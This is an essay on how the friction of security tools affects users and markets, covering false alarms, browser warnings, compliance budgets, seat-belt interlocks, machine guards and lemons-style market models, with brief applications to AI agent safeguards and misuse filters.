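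Axelsson believed that such a record would quickly "teach" the security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He did not test this, but he mentions old advice from security circles that the time to get past an alarm system is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms. Coverity's customers stopped paying attention when about 30% of alarms were false, and 98% of the example filter's blocks are wrong. A detector is useless if staff ignore all its alarms, but they waste most of their effort if they act on every one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course in which staff wait before responding.

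An individual user's experience may be worse than these averages. If a handful of people send all 100 harmful requests, everyone else sees only false alarms. Someone who makes 20 harmless requests a day will be wrongly blocked about once every ten days and will never see a correct block. She could accurately say that every block she has seen was a mistake, even though the filter stopped 90 harmful requests from other people.

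### Repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. Web browsers are a good place to study it because they show the same few warnings to millions of people. Between late April and early July 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded how users who had agreed to share data responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Some warned of malware and others of phishing, in which a fake site collects passwords. The rest were certificate warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has a secure connection to the genuine site. The table shows the share of each type that users bypassed.

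| Type of warning | Bypassed in Firefox | Bypassed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six browser warnings, although many researchers had believed that hardly anyone heeds them. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, and certificate warnings are often false alarms. An earlier study had found that about 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered one because of misconfigured servers.

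The details also fit habituation. Chrome's most common certificate warning was for certificates from an issuer the browser did not recognise. Users bypassed 82% of these warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and users bypassed only 57% of them and took longer over them. People who clicked through certificate warnings generally decided faster than people who turned back. Nearly half of those who clicked through took less than 1.5 seconds, far less than the five seconds Finucane and colleagues used to put students under time pressure.

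None of this shows that any individual became less attentive over time. A certificate from an unknown issuer triggers a warning on every visit to a site, so many of the people clicking through may have known the site and had good reason to trust it. Part of the gap between the browsers arose because Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Someone who turned away from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have bypassed one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome.

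Extra friction doesn't seem to explain why Chrome users bypassed more certificate warnings than Firefox users. Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, which might have put some Firefox users off. But malware and phishing warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, and Chrome users still bypassed more of them.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues at Google later redesigned the certificate warning so that users would understand it and obey it. They failed at the first aim, but nearly 30% more users chose to stay safe. Good design can therefore restore some of the obedience that false alarms may have reduced, even if users understand the danger no better. But it doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, and programmers who approve an AI agent's harmless actions all day will face the same problem.

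### Effort as a sign of security

Friction can also count in a safety mechanism's favor. People who cannot observe protection may look for clues to it, and some treat the effort a mechanism requires as a clue.

In *Sounds Good?* (2024), Putz, Haesler and Hollick had 45 people, mostly students, try two phone apps. Both apps let a group meeting in person exchange contact details and check that nobody has tampered with those details. In SafeSlinger, the older app, everyone enters the size of the group, finds the lowest of the group's identification numbers and compares three-word phrases across all the phones. In PairSonic, which the researchers designed, one person enters the size of the group. The phones then do most of the checking by playing sounds to one another, and the users confirm that every screen shows a green tick.

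As the researchers expected, most participants (69%) preferred PairSonic, and they gave it a median usability score of 85 out of 100, compared with 75 for SafeSlinger. But they didn't rate it as more secure. The median participant agreed that each app was secure, and those who rated one above the other split evenly. In interviews, some said that SafeSlinger's extra steps had made it feel safer. One participant thought "because it took much longer, that it's probably more secure". In fact, the typical group took only two seconds longer with SafeSlinger (35.5 seconds, compared with 33.5 for PairSonic).

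The effort that impressed these participants was also a weakness, because SafeSlinger protects a group only if its members compare the phrases carefully, and many did not. Some checked only the first word, and others compared phrases only with their neighbours. Several said they had hurried to avoid keeping everyone waiting. Putz and colleagues argue that PairSonic is less exposed to such mistakes, although they did not try to attack either app.

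The study also contains evidence for the affect heuristic. Participants who found an app easier to use tended to rate it as more secure. Ease may have made an app seem safer to some people while effort made it seem safer to others, and the two effects may have cancelled out in the averages. The study was too small to separate them.

Other experiments suggest that effort alone can increase perceived security. Consumers rated a website as more secure when it asked them to enter redundant information. Distler found in a doctoral thesis that more complex descriptions of encryption could also raise perceived security if they were carefully designed. New visual representations of encryption had no effect, so making a mechanism visible may not be enough.

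Designers can exploit this belief through security theatre, measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. In an article for the freelancing company Toptal, a product designer at the digital security firm Freja gives the example of animated progress bars. These don't protect anyone's data, but users may expect a secure system to need time for heavy processing. In an extreme case, Virus Shield showed a progress bar but had no scanner behind it. A login code also takes effort and does keep thieves out, but the user sees a few seconds of delay in either case.

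### When friction lowers a rating and when it reassures

*What parts of usable security are most important to users?* (2021), a survey of 1,452 people in Sweden, Italy and the United Kingdom, found that respondents wanted security functions to demand as little effort as possible and "just work". People who want this can still take effort as a sign of security, because liking a tool and believing it is secure are different judgements. An app store's star rating combines the two. The PairSonic study measured them separately, and its participants clearly preferred the easier app but did not rate it as more secure.

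Friction is most likely to lower a rating when it recurs often, interrupts something else, and the user can see that the alarm was false. A blocked email to a regular customer meets all these conditions. Friction is most likely to suggest protection when it is new, the user can recognise it as a check, and she has no better evidence. Comparing words with colleagues for half a minute is such a case, and the PairSonic participants had only one session to grow tired of it, whereas browser users had been seeing warnings for years.

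This account implies that the same friction could raise a user's opinion of a tool in the first week and lower it by the end of the year. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people at both times how much they like the tool and, separately, how well they think it protects them. The questions need to be separate because the bookkeeper might well come to resent her daily code and still take the effort it requires as a sign that it keeps thieves out.

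## When choosing the less bothersome tool is reasonable

A bookkeeper who would rather type a login code once a week than every day may be taking too little care of her account, or she may be right that the extra codes aren't worth the trouble. Security departments have tended to assume carelessness. Adams and Sasse (1999) argued in *Users Are Not the Enemy* that security rules cause much of the behaviour that looks careless. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from employees of a technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he wrote his down because he had to change it every month. Others numbered their passwords (name1, name2, name3), then confused them and wrote those down too.

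People in the study accepted friction when they could see a reason for it. At the construction firm, where security was weak and the threats were obvious, employees took exemplary care of their own passwords. By contrast, one manager doubted that hacking was a problem because he had never seen any.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal burden of following a rule against what they would gain from it. The paper proposes that each person has a limited amount of effort to put into security, the compliance budget, and complies less once it runs out. *Comply or die is dead*, which reports later interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke security policies because they thought the policies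 conflicted with productive work.

If the budget is real, the effort a tool requires can crowd out other precautions. A bookkeeper who has used up her patience on daily codes may stop locking her screen at lunch. She should then consider how much protection each tool gives for the effort, and the weekly code (tool B) does well by that measure. Its 46 codes a year lower her chance of a break-in by 1 percentage point. The daily code (tool A) requires another 184 codes and lowers the chance by a further 0.8 points, so each extra code gives only a fifth as much protection.

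Users get little help deciding how to use their effort budget. Redmiles (2019), in *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education*, found that security experts were unable or unwilling to narrow down the hundreds of things they tell people to do. But seventeen interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is, or whether effort spent on one rule reduces the effort left for another.

### Herley's comparison of time and losses

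Some advice may not be worth following even for a user with plenty of patience. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compared the time that security advice takes with the harm it could prevent. His main example is the advice to read web addresses carefully in order to spot phishing sites. He made these assumptions about the United States:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
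|---|---|
| Adults online | 180 million |
| Value of an hour of a user's time | $14.50 (twice the minimum wage) |
| Time spent reading web addresses | 1 minute a day |
| Share of users who fall for phishing in a year | 0.37% |
| Time each victim spends sorting it out | 10 hours |
| Share of phishing that the advice prevents | 100%, the most it could prevent |

Following the advice to read addresses takes each user 365 minutes a year. Without it, 0.37% of users would fall victim to phishing each year and spend 600 minutes each sorting things out, an average of 2.22 minutes per user. The advice therefore takes 164 times as much time as the attack. Across all 180 million users, the time spent reading addresses is worth $15.9 billion a year, and the time victims spend sorting things out is worth $96 million.

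The comparison leaves out stolen money because American banks refunded nearly all of it. Including it would change little. Herley put total phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which is worth another 1.4 minutes of a user's time.

Herley also calculates that users should spend no more than 0.36 seconds a day on phishing advice. In that example he assumes that the advice halves the risk, which would make the limit 0.18 seconds. The 0.36 figure is correct only if the advice removes the risk entirely.

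The conclusion would hold even if the assumptions were far off. Even if the advice worked perfectly, the average victim would have to lose about 1,640 hours, or $24,000, for a minute a day to be worthwhile. A stronger objection is that 0.37% is the victim rate among people who already take some precautions, and the protection those precautions give depends on what the rate would be without them. Herley's evidence that most users ignore the advice weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

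His discussion of certificate warnings shows how such a calculation can miss some of the protection. He could find no evidence that a warning had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms. But he also observes that phishers avoided using certificates because a faulty one would trigger a warning. If the warnings kept attackers from impersonating secure sites, they protected people who never saw a warning about a real attack.

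The same method can show when the bookkeeper should prefer tool B. Suppose that each code takes ten seconds to enter.

| | Tool B (weekly code) | Tool A (daily code) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on codes in a year | 8 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Fall in the yearly chance of a break-in | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Better than no tool if a break-in costs her more than | 13 hours | 35 hours |

Tool A is the better choice only if a break-in would take up more than about 64 hours of her time, because A requires 31 more minutes of typing than B and lowers the risk by only 0.8 percentage points more. If a break-in would take up 10 hours, neither tool is worth using. At 40 hours, B is the better choice, even though A protects her better.

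### What people choose when they know the odds

Herley's argument shows that ignoring advice can be sensible, but not that users ignore it for sensible reasons. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested how well people choose when they know the risk. They recruited 150 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each one a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. Participants had to log in daily for five days to earn or keep the money.

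Redmiles and colleagues ran an experiment in which a sign-up page showed each participant the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account: 1%, 20% or 50%. The page offered a login code by text message, which it said would prevent either 50% or 90% of hacks. The researchers valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour and calculated whether each person was better off, on average, with or without the code. The 125 people who finished the first round made the better choice 48% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random. In a second round with newly assigned risks, 58% of the 107 people who finished made the better choice.

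Some of the mistakes came from accepting friction rather than avoiding it. At the lowest risk, the code was never worth using because it saved at most 4.5 cents, but 67% of participants turned it on in the first round and 54% in the second. At the highest risk, where the code was always worthwhile, 63% turned it on in the first round and 75% in the second. Many people accepted friction for almost no benefit, which is evidence against the idea that users simply choose whatever bothers them least.

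Participants gave some weight to protection. In the first round, they were more likely to turn on the code when the stated risk was higher and when the code was more effective, but these conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in their choices. In the second round, the best predictor was what someone had done in the first, which alone explained 35% of the variation. Adding how long each person had taken to sign up and log in raised this to 52%, and adding the stated risk and other conditions raised it to 61%. Habit thus mattered most, and people's experience of friction seems to have mattered somewhat more than the odds they were shown.

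These participants also knew the odds, which real users almost never do. The experiment could not show how a loss changes people's choices, because fewer than ten participants who had lost their money returned for the second round.

Even with perfect information, the right choice would differ from person to person. Redmiles and colleagues considered a hypothetical in which Mechanical Turk offered login codes, using invented but plausible risks for its workers. If every worker used the codes, the time spent on them would be worth $126 a week more per 1,000 workers than the losses they prevented. If only the workers who stood to gain used them, the group would gain $96 instead. A reviewer who earns very little on the site could therefore be right that the codes waste her time, even if they would be worthwhile for a full-time worker.

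### A trial of phishing training

Many employees would rather skip phishing training, and a large trial suggests that the usual kind gives them little reason to take it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who were randomly assigned to five groups. Every employee received a simulated phishing email in each of eight months during 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that particular email, and either static or interactive. In the fifth, the control group, they saw only an error message.

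The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, and the researchers' model put the relative reduction at 9.5%. The wording of the email mattered far more, as 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% in one about the holiday policy. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course and how likely they were to click, although that comparison was not randomised.

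More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They may have judged correctly that the training would not help them, though it may also have achieved little because so few people read it. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one but did not complete it. The researchers caution that people who finish such exercises may simply be more careful. Completing a static page was not associated with improvement.

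Other kinds of training may work better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an earlier field experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher with 355 university students and staff. Mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause over a message, made them less likely to fall for phishing than training in rules or no training. An employee who has sat through several useless courses could reasonably expect the next to be useless too, and would then miss one that worked.

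### Protection that people switch off

Friction also affects protection directly, because a tool protects nobody while it is switched off. A simple formula combines the two:

delivered protection = catch rate × share of use

Suppose a strict filter catches 95% of attacks but annoys people so much that only 40% keep it on. It stops 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, of all attacks. A milder filter that catches 70% and stays on for 90% of people stops 63%. The strict filter would need to stay on for about 66% of people to match that. Someone choosing a filter for a whole company therefore has good reason to ask how annoying it is, even if she cares only about protection.

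The formula is accurate only if attacks are equally likely whether the tool is on or off. It overstates protection if people switch the tool off mainly when danger is high. The formula gives a figure of 86% of attacks stopped for a filter that catches 95% of attacks while on and is on 90% of the time. But if half of all attacks come while the filter is off, it stops only 48%.

#### The seat-belt interlock

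Regulators required American cars of the 1974 model year to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver had pulled out or fastened the seat belt, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies to increase seat-belt use. This tested friction on a national scale. Cars of the previous year had only a light and a buzzer, which drivers could easily defeat. The interlock was harder to ignore but less reliable. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that sensors in the passenger seat could mistake a bag of groceries for a person and keep the car from starting.

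The interlock worked at first. At 138 observation sites in and around six cities, 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67% and 28%. A belt protects only a driver who wears it, so the interlock roughly doubled the protection that belts provided. But the gain shrank as drivers disconnected or bypassed the system, in some cars by unplugging it. Buckling up takes a few seconds on every trip, whereas a driver had to disconnect the interlock only once. In an earlier trial with rental cars, a third of drivers had said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

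Drivers also sent Congress a flood of angry letters, and the House of Representatives then voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, according to *SAFETY*, a 1974 news report in Time. The resulting law also banned regulators from requiring a continuous buzzer, so they required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds instead. In a study of 818 rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second version wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported in the late 1970s that overall belt use had fallen from 25% to about 20% in three years.

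The interlock's history supports the formula but not a general preference for less friction. Although drivers hated the interlock and some bypassed it, it got far more people to wear belts than the milder device that replaced it. Opposition ended the interlock, and many of its opponents did not believe that belts protected them. In a 1978 survey, many people who didn't wear belts thought belts were dangerous. Belt use rose substantially only after states began to require it. By 2002 it had reached 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% in the others.

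#### Machine guards

Factory workers bypass safety mechanisms that can save their fingers. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace-safety specialists. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27% of the machines at the companies they knew, 17% temporarily and 10% permanently. These are estimates from a self-selected sample. An earlier survey of about 1,000 experts for HVBG, one of DGUV's predecessors, put the figure at 37% or more.

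The more a safeguard got in the way, the more often workers seem to have defeated it. Of the respondents, 45% said workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. The figure was 32% for fixed guards, such as fences, and only 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV explains that people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. A light barrier can therefore provide more protection than a door that prevents injuries equally well when in use.

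Workers most often defeated safeguards while finding and clearing faults, which 63% of survey respondents mentioned, followed by setting up and repairing machines. These jobs often require someone to watch the moving parts closely, so the guard may be missing when a hand is most likely to be near them. A guard that is in place for 90% of the day may therefore provide much less than 90% of its protection. Where the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do the job with the guard in place, workers may have little choice but to remove it. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, gives an estimate of 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards.

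### Rare disasters

The case for the less bothersome tool depends on knowing how much harm a failure would do, which is hard to learn from experience. Suppose that the bookkeeper would lose 10 hours in 98% of break-ins, but the other 2% would ruin her business, a loss equivalent to 5,000 hours. The average loss is about 110 hours, well above the 64 hours at which tool A becomes the better choice. If she has had one break-in, she almost certainly lost only 10 hours, and she will conclude that even tool B is not worth the trouble. She would get the wrong answer even if she reasoned perfectly from that experience, and people who learn from experience also tend to underweight rare events.

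Averages can also understate how bad a disaster is for the person who suffers it. Herley criticises security experts for warning about the worst case when users care about the average. With a victimisation rate of 0.37%, a victim loses 270 times the average loss per user, so the warnings can greatly exaggerate what most people stand to lose. His point is persuasive when the worst case is ten hours of phone calls to the bank, but less so when it is a lost hand or bankruptcy. People may sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid such outcomes, as they do when they buy insurance.

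### Harm to other people

So far, the bookkeeper has counted only her own losses. If she would lose 10 hours to a break-in, neither tool is worth her time. But if her firm's clients would also lose the equivalent of 200 hours, the daily code is the best choice for everyone taken together. Economists call the clients' losses an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than the one making the choice. (Herley uses the word more broadly, for the indirect costs of crime, including users' own effort.) The bookkeeper can weigh her own effort and losses correctly and still choose less protection than is best for everyone.

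Externalities don't justify every annoying precaution. In Herley's example, the precaution still isn't worthwhile when the banks' losses are included, because the losses are $60 million and the users' time is worth $15.9 billion. Externalities matter most where one person's convenience puts others in serious danger. A worker who permanently removes a machine's guard also endangers colleagues who don't know that it is gone. A manager who tolerates this gets faster production without risking injury himself, and half of DGUV's respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. Among companies that tolerated the practice, 37% had had an accident because of it, compared with 18% of those that did not.

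Some AI safeguards mainly protect the buyer. If a company uses an AI agent to organise its files, a safeguard that stops the agent from deleting them protects the company's own property. The company has to deal with the interruptions and would also suffer the loss of its files, so it has a selfish reason to find the right balance. It may misjudge the risk, but it would choose better with an accurate estimate of how often agents delete files and how often the safeguard stops them.

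Other safeguards protect mainly third parties. A misuse filter stops a chatbot from helping someone defraud or injure people who have probably never dealt with the company that bought the filter. The filter that wrongly blocks 5,000 of a million requests and correctly blocks 90 wastes about 167 hours of the buyer's staff time if each wrong block takes two minutes. If each correct block spares an outsider 10 hours of trouble, outsiders save 900 hours. The filter is well worth having overall, but a buyer that considered only its own interests would be better off without it.

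A buyer may still want the filter out of conscience or fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Many safeguards also protect both the buyer and outsiders, as when a filter stops an agent from emailing clients' bank details to a stranger. But when the harm falls entirely on outsiders, telling a selfish buyer exactly how many frauds each filter prevents won't help, because it would still choose the one that interrupts its staff least.

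## Why the market does not reward better protection

A company that sells login checks can spend its development budget on stopping more break-ins or on making the checks less of a nuisance. Customers will notice a less annoying check within weeks, but they may never notice better protection. Economists have several models of markets in which companies do not profit from improving what customers cannot see.

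### The lemons model

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the sellers can tell them apart. Its main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

The same reasoning applies to security tools. Suppose strong protection is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while weak protection is worth 40 and costs 20. If buyers could tell the two apart, both kinds would sell. Because they can't, every tool sells at the same price. If half the tools on offer are strong, a tool picked at random is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 to a buyer, who will pay no more than that. Sellers of strong tools would lose at least 10 on each sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only weak tools remain, they will pay at most 40.

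If sellers can't change what they sell, the outcome depends on the starting mix. When a share q of the tools is strong, buyers will pay up to 40 + 60q. This covers the cost of a strong tool if q is at least two-thirds, so strong tools can stay on the market. But a software company, unlike the owner of a used car, can choose the quality of what it sells. When both kinds of tool sell at the same price, a weak one earns 60 more per sale. Akerlof points out that the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, because one good product barely changes what buyers expect of the rest. If every company follows this incentive, even a market that began with nine strong tools in ten will end up with weak ones.

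When there are many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At a price p, owners offer only cars with a quality of p or less. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so the average car is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer. No cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

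### Lemons in computer security

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson used this model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. He thought the problem was worse when the person who judges a product doesn't suffer if it fails. He wrote that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

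Anderson also described a case in which the friction fell on programmers rather than users. Companies that make operating systems need programmers to write software for them, and strict security makes that work harder. Companies competing for programmers therefore had good reason to release systems with little security and leave users with the consequences.

*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) gives the best-known example of a security lemon. The maker of Secustick, a USB memory stick, claimed that it erased itself after several wrong passwords and that the French intelligence service had approved it. The website Tweakers.net found that the stick had no self-destruct feature, did not encrypt the data, and had a password that anyone could easily get past. Schneier, a security expert, had just received an encrypted stick from Kingston Technology and could not tell whether it was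 any better. A secure stick takes longer to design and test, so the insecure one costs less and reaches the shops sooner.

Schneier says the same thing happened with firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. More than a hundred products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The few that succeeded were easy to set up and use and "didn't annoy users too much", but they were not the most secure. He gives no measurements of how secure the losing products were, so the claim rests on his recollection as an informed observer.

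### Sellers who do not know either

The lemons model assumes that sellers know how good their products are. Whoever wrote Secustick's software presumably knew that it encrypted nothing. But Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that sellers of security usually know no more than buyers about whether their products work. Anyone can test a gate by kicking it, but pressing a burglar alarm's buttons shows only that it beeps. A burglar hired to test the alarm would find only some of the gaps, and real burglars look for the rest. Grigg classifies markets by who has the information, and he calls products that neither side can judge silver bullets.

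| | Buyer knows the quality or risk | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks best) | Silver bullets (security) |

Buyers who can't judge how well a security tool protects them can still choose tools that help them avoid blame. Suppose three banks each use a different tool, A, B or C, and thieves break into the bank that uses A. The other two can tell the public that they use something better, and the bad publicity may cost the first bank more than the theft. If it had bought all three tools, its rivals could not have pointed to one it lacked. Every bank has this incentive, so if the three tools together cost less than the bad publicity, they will all end up buying all three. The industry then calls the set "best practice". A bank that replaces C with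 something better but unfamiliar will be blamed after its next break-in. Its rivals also have a reason to ridicule the new tool, since otherwise they might have to buy it too.

The two models predict different things.

| | Lemons | Silver bullets |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers pay for | The average protection they expect | Safety from blame |
| Prices | Fall to what weak protection is worth | Can stay high whatever the protection |
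| What buyers choose | Cheap, weak products | The same products as everyone else |
| Effect of making sellers reveal what they know | Large | Small, because they know little |

Grigg proposed testing his model by asking security companies which of their competitors' secrets they would most like to have. Choosing customer lists would support the model, while choosing threat databases would count against it. He admits his evidence is anecdotal. Both models may be true of the same product, since a company can know whether its memory stick encrypts data without knowing whether thieves will get around the encryption.

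*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a Financial Cryptography blog post defending the silver-bullet model, quotes a survey by the research firm Forrester for Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies surveyed rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This suggests that the ratings had little to do with protection, but companies with more incidents may have had equally good controls and faced more attackers. The post acknowledges that the survey does not show which of the two models is right.

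### Why tools are easier to add than to remove

A seller who isn't sure that a product works has a reason to advertise the need for it while promising little about what it does. For example, Grigg quotes a disclaimer that a product "may not be suitable for your purpose". A single break-in can refute the claim "This product is all you need", but Herley showed that nobody can refute claims like "You are not safe without this product".

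Herley also warns against treating several measures as necessary when each is merely enough to stop one kind of attack. It may be impossible to follow them all at once. For example, a rule against storing passwords anywhere stops thieves who search desks, and a rule requiring a long random password for each account stops guessing, but someone with a hundred accounts can't follow both. If nobody can show that either rule is unnecessary, both will stay in force and users will face the friction of both. In Grigg's model, by contrast, tools stay on the best-practice list because whoever drops one first risks the blame.

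### Interviews with security leaders

Joseph Hubback, a consultant, interviewed more than 100 people between April and September 2020 about whether security products work. Of those interviewed, 90% thought the technology was not as effective as it needed to be, according to his report, *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (Debate Security, 2020).

Hubback later stated this result more strongly. *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* (Shread, 2022) reports that he told a 2022 industry conference that 90% of the people he spoke to were buying technologies that did not do what vendors claimed. The original report also concludes that products are less effective than promised, but it does not attach the 90% figure to that conclusion. Only about half of the interviewees were heads of security, who are the usual buyers, and the rest included vendors, testers, company chairs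 and government officials.

Hubback approached people for their expertise rather than at random. Most were based in the United Kingdom or the United States, and financial companies were the best represented. Garrison Technology, which sells security products, paid for his time and helped with the analysis, but he kept editorial control. The trade association techUK's summary, *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Report* (2020), describes the report as a joint release by Debate Security and Garrison. Garrison supplies some of the most demanding government customers and might gain from more independent testing, the report's main recommendation.

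Everyone who saw a problem with the technology agreed that its cause was economic, but only after Hubback suggested this. The 90% figure also reflects opinions about something most interviewees could not measure. None referred to a common definition of effectiveness, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to work out how they judged it.

The interviews are better evidence of how companies buy. More than half of the heads of security mentioned advice from peers without being asked. Only 35% mentioned certificates or standards, and about 20% mentioned penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. One chief technology officer estimated that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job and that only 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed.

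Much of this fits the silver-bullet model. The chairman of a financial company said that boards want to "make sure you are in the pack". Heads of security described inheriting old tools they did not understand and were afraid to remove. But buyers also complained of exaggerated claims, as the lemons model would predict. When Hubback presented the lemons explanation at the conference, another panellist objected that vendors were not trying to make lemons. He thought companies' computer systems were too complex for any single tool to do what the marketing promises.

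### Why competition moves to friction

Neither model explains why sellers would put their effort into reducing friction in particular, but one that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 does. In their model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. The more the employer rewards the measured tasks, the less effort she puts into the others. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. In a security market, the buyers correspond to the employer and the seller to the employee.

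Suppose a company has ten months of development work to divide between friction (f months) and protection (p months). Each additional month on a task achieves less than the one before, and the total benefit to a buyer is √f + √p. The best split for the buyer is five months on each. But buyers pay only for what they notice. If they notice all of the reduction in friction but only a fraction k of the improvement in protection, the company's revenue is

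revenue = √f + k√p, where f + p = 10

The company earns most when a little more work on either task would bring in the same revenue. That happens when 1/(2√f) = k/(2√p), which simplifies to p = k²f.

| Fraction of protection that buyers notice (k) | Months on friction | Months on protection | Benefit to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
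| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Because k is squared, the time spent on protection falls quickly as k falls. If buyers notice only half of the improvement in protection, it gets two months of work instead of five. A stronger reward for low friction reduces that time further. If k is 1/3 and buyers start paying twice as much for each reduction in friction, the time spent on protection falls from a month to about eight days, even though nobody values protection less. Product reviews could have this effect. Schneier complains that many firewall reviews compared how much traffic the products could handle, rather than how secure they were, because traffic was easy to measure.

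Debate Security's interviews contain some direct evidence of this shift. One interviewee said that engineers at some vendors had seen secure products sell badly and now worked on products that would sell. Sellers also spend heavily on persuasion. According to figures cited by Debate Security, six large security companies spent 41% of their revenue on sales and marketing in 2016–17, compared with 19% at Cisco and 17% at Microsoft.

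The model exaggerates the conflict by treating the two tasks as entirely separate. People switch off or ignore tools that annoy them, so buyers who reward low friction also get some protection. They are least likely to get the kinds of protection that don't affect users' daily experience, such as catching attacks the tool used to miss.

### Reputation, repeat purchase and expert buyers

The cybersecurity market has grown, whereas the simple lemons model predicts a shrinking market of cheap products. Debate Security reports that spending on cybersecurity rose by 58% in five years and that buyers could choose from thousands of vendors.

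In *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality*, Creane and Jeitschko (2012) offer one explanation of how good products can survive. In their example, ten sellers each offer one unit. Five units are of high quality and cost 2.20 each to make, while the other five cost 1.50 each. All ten sellers make a profit at the price of 2.25. An eleventh seller would push the price down to about 2.03. The high-quality sellers would then leave, and the price would fall to 1.50 at most. Potential entrants foresee this and stay out, so the good products remain. But this explanation holds only if few new sellers enter, and heads of security told Hubback that new vendors appeared every week. The silver-bullet model fits the growth in spending better, because fear of blame can keep demand high even if protection is poor.

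Reputation is a more general objection to the lemons model. Akerlof himself noted that customers can punish a disappointing brand by not buying from it again. A reader of Schneier's article argued that a used-car seller makes one sale and doesn't care about his reputation, while a software company wants its customers to buy the next version.

This works only if customers notice that a product is weak. Suppose a company charges 100 a year per user for a tool it describes as strong. It earns 20 of that if the tool is strong and 80 if it secretly supplies a weak one. A user's yearly chance of a break-in is 0.2% with the strong tool and 1% with the weak one, the same rates as for the daily and weekly login codes. Customers stay for up to ten years but leave for good if they become suspicious.

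| Customer | Leaves after a year with | Ten-year profit per user, strong tool | Ten-year profit per user, weak tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Any break-in | 198 | 765 |
| Firm with 150 users | Any break-in | 73 | 103 |
| Firm with 1,500 users | More than eight break-ins | 197 | 83 |

Cheating a single user is very profitable because she will probably never find out. The firm with 150 users has a break-in in 78% of years with the weak tool and 26% of years with the strong one. If it leaves its seller after any break-in, it often punishes an honest one, and cheating still pays. Only the largest firm has enough break-ins to tell the tools apart, so honesty is more profitable for its seller. Ten firms with 150 users each could do equally well by pooling their break-in counts, but not by just asking one another whether they are happy with a product.

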